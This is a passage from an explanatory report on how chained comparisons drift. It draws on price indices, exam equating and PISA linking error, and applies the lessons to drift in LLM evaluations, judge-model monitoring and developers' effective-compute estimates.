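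For fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, with an increase in every pair. The models were the same, so the voters, their questions or the website must have changed. Controlling for question type, question language and website changes did not remove the trend, and the same voters grew harsher over time. Across the whole site, the share rose only from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent, although a typical model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one of May 2023. Anyone tracking only that share would have concluded that models had hardly improved.

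The votes for one model over another drifted less. In 2024, the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model of a pair showed no trend. The researchers also corrected for the harsher verdicts by re-anchoring. For each model, they estimated how much stricter voters had become each month using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the result. This cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The correction worked because voters had become stricter towards all the models alike. It would not have corrected an effect specific to one model, like the one METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

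*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies frozen items to automatic grading, where one language model (the judge) scores the answers of another (the product), and the judge's provider may update it without notice. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items. At regular intervals the current judge scores one of them again, and the software tracks the gap between its score and the human label. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so a shift in the gap must come from the judge. Li replaced the judge with a different version in 60 runs, and the method detected the change in all 60 without ever attributing it to the product. In another 120 runs, Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also set off the alarm for the product. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of them.

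Li also tried what he calls the usual industry practice, testing the gap on a rolling window at the 5 per cent level each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed. A single test at that level raises a false alarm one time in twenty, but repeating it after every score creates many more chances for one. Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The wealth starts at 1, and if the claim is true the bets have no expected profit, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the team checks.

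The loop check has the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer who runs it once per chain and investigates every gap above 1.1 will find at least one such gap in ten independent loops about 34 per cent of the time, even if all its estimates are unbiased. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten loops near 5 per cent, the developer would have to raise the limit to about 1.5, a factor of 4.5 between the two estimates. That would make small biases even harder to detect.

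## What have price statistics and exam scoring learned about chained comparisons?

Price statisticians and exam designers both chain comparisons, and have found that a long chain can drift far from the truth even when every link looks sound. The main remedy in both fields is to link each new month or exam to several earlier ones instead of one. That remedy and the arithmetic of random error also apply to effective compute, but the amount of drift measured in these fields doesn't, because a developer has far less data and must extrapolate a curve.

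### Choosing a basket

A price index compares the cost of the same goods in two periods. A Laspeyres index takes the quantities people bought in the earlier period and divides their cost at the later prices by their cost at the earlier prices. A Paasche index does the same with the quantities from the later period. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. Economists prefer it and a few similar "superlative" formulas because they account for shoppers switching to whatever has become cheaper.

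A fixed-base index compares every month directly with one base month, as a developer does when it compares every model with M0. A chained index compares each month with the one before and multiplies the results. Statisticians use chained indexes because products keep disappearing from shops. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, notes that in many economies 2 or 3 per cent of price quotes disappear each month. At that rate, only 16 to 30 per cent of the original products would be left after five years, and a fixed-base index would use only those. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* adds that a fixed-base index leaves out items that were not on sale in the base period, such as seasonal ones.

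### A price that returns and an index that doesn't

In 1901 C. M. Walsh proposed a test for chained indices. Add an artificial final period in which every price and quantity returns to its starting value, then multiply all the links together:

P(0→1) · P(1→2) · P(2→0) = 1

If the product isn't 1, the index has chain drift. Diewert gives an example with two goods and four periods, in which period 4 is identical to period 1.

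| Period | Price of A | Quantity of A | Price of B | Quantity of B | Fixed-base Fisher | Chained Fisher | Chained Laspeyres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 |

Good A goes on sale at half price in period 2, and shoppers stock up. The price returns to normal in period 3, but they still have plenty at home and buy only one unit. Quantities this extreme do occur, as when Dutch shoppers bought about a thousand times the usual volume of a detergent when its price halved.

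The drift comes from the quantities. Going into the sale, the Laspeyres index is 105/110 and the Paasche index is 2,600/5,100, so the Fisher link is 0.698. Coming out of it, the Laspeyres index is 5,100/2,600 and the Paasche index is 101/100.5, so the Fisher link is 1.404. The product of the two links is 0.979. If demand had returned to 10 units in period 3, the second link would have been 1.434 and the product exactly 1. Every price was recorded correctly, yet the chained Fisher index shows a 2 per cent fall that never happened, and the chained Laspeyres index shows an 87 per cent rise. After twelve such sales, the chained Fisher index would be 0.78.

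### Nineteen supermarket categories

Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, measured this drift on real purchases. Their checkout data covered more than 8,000 products in 19 categories, sold in over 100 stores in one Australian city during the 65 weeks from February 1997. They calculated each index from quarterly, monthly and weekly average prices, so chaining across the same 15 months required 4, 14 and 64 links respectively.

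The chained Fisher index for toilet paper rose 0.43 per cent with quarterly links, but fell 1.39 per cent with monthly links and 20.14 per cent with weekly links. Relative to the quarterly chain, the weekly chain fell about 0.36 per cent per link, too little to notice in a single week. A chained Laspeyres index for the same product rose 6.71 per cent with quarterly links and 11,855 per cent with weekly ones. The version published in 2011, *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, reports that the choice of week, month or quarter changed chained estimates by 0.28 to 29.73 per cent for a superlative index, and by as much as 46,000 per cent or more for a non-superlative one.

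Direct comparisons between the first and last periods were much steadier than chained ones. When Ivancic and colleagues pooled sales across stores in their 2009 paper, the average direct Fisher increase across the 19 categories was 1.77 per cent with quarterly data and 2.00 per cent with weekly data. The weekly and quarterly chained estimates differed by about 8 per cent on average.

De Haan and van der Grient (2011), in *Eliminating chain drift in price indexes based on scanner data*, describe frequent chaining as the usual way to handle disappearing products, but warn that it causes chain drift when sales make prices and quantities bounce. Chaining more often therefore deals with disappearing products but makes the drift worse.

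### Comparing every month with every other

Ivancic and colleagues borrowed their remedy from international price comparisons, where no country is the natural base. The method, known as GEKS after the statisticians Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, starts with a Fisher index between every pair of periods. The index from period a to period b is then the geometric mean of all the routes that pass through one period l:

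GEKS(a→b) = [Π P(a→l) · P(l→b)]^(1/T)

where l runs over all T periods, including a and b. The result is the same whether a statistician compares two periods directly or through any third, so it can't drift. It is also the joint fit from the discussion of re-anchoring, for the case where every pair has been compared and all comparisons count equally.

In Diewert's example, GEKS returns exactly to 1 in period 4. With monthly data, the chained Fisher index was below the GEKS index in 15 or 16 of the 19 categories, depending on whether Ivancic and colleagues pooled the stores. The largest shortfall was about 5 per cent over 15 months. Nearly all the gaps have the same sign, so they look like a bias that recurs in every link rather than random noise.

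The disadvantage of GEKS is that each new period changes the old figures. In Diewert's example, the index for period 2 is 0.698 when only two periods exist, 0.702 after the third and 0.701 after the fourth. Consumer price indices are traditionally not revised after publication, so Ivancic and colleagues calculate GEKS on only the latest 13 months and multiply the published index by the change between the last two months. After 15 months, the result differed from the full GEKS index by at most 0.16 per cent. Only two months had been added this way by then, so the comparison doesn't test the method over decades.

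Each addition, or splice, is a link in a new chain, although these links are more reliable than month-to-month ones. Statisticians disagree about where to join the windows. Some use the last month of the old window, while others use its second month or its middle. Diewert thinks averaging over all the months the two windows share is probably safest. He also proposes a different method that links each month to the earlier month with the most similar pattern of prices and quantities, instead of always to the month just before it.

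### Linking one exam to the next

An exam board that sets a new paper each year needs scores from different years to be comparable. Equating puts scores from different sets of questions on one scale. Haertel (2004), in *The behavior of linking items in test equating*, gives the example of professional certification, where fairness requires a constant passing standard.

Average scores alone can't show whether a new exam paper is harder or its candidates are weaker. The exam board therefore puts a set of shared questions, the anchor, in both papers. Suppose this year's candidates average 60 marks on the new paper and 12 on the anchor, and last year's averaged 62 on the old paper and 11 on the anchor. The standard deviation is 10 marks on both papers and 3 on the anchor. A score of 70 on the new paper is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 15 on the anchor. Last year,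 15 on the anchor was 4/3 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 75.3 on the old paper. The new paper is therefore harder, and a 70 on it is equivalent to about 75 on the old one.

Psychometricians call this chained linear equating, because it links the papers through the anchor in two steps. Next year's paper links to this year's in the same way, and the chain grows. Each equating has sampling error because a different group of candidates would have produced slightly different averages. If each equating uses two new groups of 1,000 candidates, and scores on the paper and the anchor have a correlation of 0.8, an average candidate's equated score has a standard error of about 0.28 marks after one equating. After 25 equatings with independent errors, the standard error is five times as large, about 1.4 marks.

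The standard error of measurement is the typical gap between a candidate's score and the average the same candidate would get over many equivalent papers. For a test like this one with a reliability of 0.9, it is about 3 marks. In *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, Guo (2010) found that accumulated equating error can become too large to neglect beside the standard error of measurement. Guo's formula updates the accumulated error after each equating and needs only summary statistics from past exams. A developer that stored its readings and their errors could keep a similar running total of accumulated error.

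*Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* examines 44 administrations of the SAT, the American university admissions test. Score conversions that relied on a single link drifted further than those that used several. This evidence is indirect because the study tracks the conversions and doesn't observe the equating errors. In *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, Battauz (2011) worked out how to average the conversions between two exam papers connected by several routes, and how to calculate the standard error of that average.

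Exam researchers also have a version of Walsh's test. In *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, Gafni and Melamed ran chains of equatings that started and ended at the same test, so any difference between a candidate's actual and equated score was an error. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because an exam board that never adjusted scores would pass perfectly, as would a price index that always stood at 1.

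Haberman (2010) shows in *Limits on the Accuracy of Linking* that sampling error sets a lower bound on the error of a link, whatever statistical method the exam board uses. He notes that this limit matters most for programmes with a very large number of exam papers.

### Publishing the error of a link

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, has an error that larger samples can't reduce. Its content, framework or delivery changes somewhat with each cycle, and these changes can shift scores even if pupils' skills stay the same. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* explains that comparisons over time therefore include a "linking error". It enters the standard error of a change as an extra term:

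standard error of change = √(SE_old² + SE_new² + link²)

Suppose, for illustration, that a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each cycle and the linking error is 3 points. The standard error of the change between two cycles is then 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 without the linking error, so the change has to exceed about 9 points instead of 7 to be statistically significant. A few points matter on this scale. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* equates 20 points with about a year of schooling, and reports that average mathematics scores fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025.

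The linking error moves every country's trend in the same direction, so it doesn't affect rankings within one cycle. It resembles the error in a baseline curve used for all of a developer's links.

A developer could publish a similar figure whenever it changes its test. For the seven models that METR scored on both its old and new tasks, the log ratio of new to old horizons had a standard deviation of 0.45. Treating the seven as a random sample gives a linking error of 0.45/√7, or 0.17, which is about 19 per cent. That is probably too small, because the horizons of older and newer models shifted in opposite directions.

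### What carries over to effective compute

The baseline recipe corresponds to the shopping basket. In the noise-free example of path dependence, M2 had 27.9 times the effective compute of M0 when measured with M0's recipe and 16 times when measured with M2's. These correspond to the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, and their geometric mean, 21.1x, corresponds to the Fisher index. The chain in that example also gave 21.1x, but only because M1 was exactly halfway between M0 and M2 on a log scale.

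A developer can apply Walsh's test by adding a return link from the newest model to M0, with the newest recipe as the baseline. In the example, the links are 5.28, 4 and 1/16, so their product is 1.32 instead of 1. The return link is easier to estimate than the others because M0's loss lies within the range of the new recipe's ladder, so staff don't have to extrapolate. But like the loop check, the test can't detect an error that all the links share.

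The square-root rule applies to models for the same reason as to exams, provided that each link has its own independent error. Overlapping links also help. If every comparison had an independent error of 0.2, the error in the multiple between M0 and M5 would be 0.45 for the plain chain, 0.23 when each model is compared with its two predecessors, and 0.12 when all 15 possible pairs are compared and fitted together. Haberman's point about lower bounds still holds, though. If staff read each model's loss only once, no way of combining the comparisons can remove the errors in the readings of M0 and M5.

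Diewert's idea of linking the most similar periods may also suit models. Comparisons between two recipes are most reliable when their loss curves are nearly parallel, as those of the Retro and modern Transformers are. If a new model's recipe is more like M2's than M4's, linking it to M2 could be better, even though that link covers a longer distance.

### What doesn't carry over

Chained indices of supermarket prices drift mainly because prices fall and then return to where they were, while quantities take longer to recover. Effective compute mostly rises and seldom returns to an earlier level, so the 20 per cent fall for toilet paper doesn't indicate how much a chain of models will drift. Diewert points out that chaining brings the Laspeyres and Paasche indices closer together when prices and quantities follow smooth trends. Chaining also narrows the gap in the example of path dependence,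 where the direct comparisons with the old and new recipes differ by a factor of 1.74 and the corresponding chains, 21.1x and 16x, differ by a factor of 1.32.

A price statistician might therefore recommend chaining for models, but that advice depends on the aim. Price statisticians treat the Laspeyres and Paasche indices as bounds on the true cost of living. On its natural reading, Anthropic's 2024 rule required measuring growth in compute spent on the last assessed model's recipe, which is the Laspeyres figure. A chained estimate that falls between the two indices is too low for that rule.

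Revisions are less of a problem for a developer than for a statistical agency. Pensions don't depend on past effective-compute estimates, so staff can refit every model since M0 whenever a new one arrives. They also don't need a rolling window, since each full assessment starts a new set of comparisons. But if adding M4 raises the estimate for M3 from 3.8x to 4.2x, the full assessment was due at M3, and the revision comes too late for it to happen on time.

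The smallest of the 19 supermarket categories had over 225,000 observations, and the SAT study had 44 administrations, but a developer may train only five models between assessments. With so few, it can't measure its own drift from experience, and one unusual model can dominate any average.

Equating also assumes that the anchor questions work the same way for both groups of candidates. This is reasonable for students in successive years because they have had similar schooling. Successive models can differ far more, and a question that was hard for one may be trivial for the next. Frozen test text, the nearest equivalent to an anchor, has the same weakness.

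Price indices use prices that shoppers paid, and equating converts scores that candidates achieved. An effective-compute multiple instead relies on extrapolating to a model that nobody trained, which is the old recipe scaled up until it matches the new model. Applying GEKS to models would require many such extrapolations, because each old recipe would be a baseline for every later model. The formula would also give the longest extrapolation the same weight as a comparison between neighbouring models.
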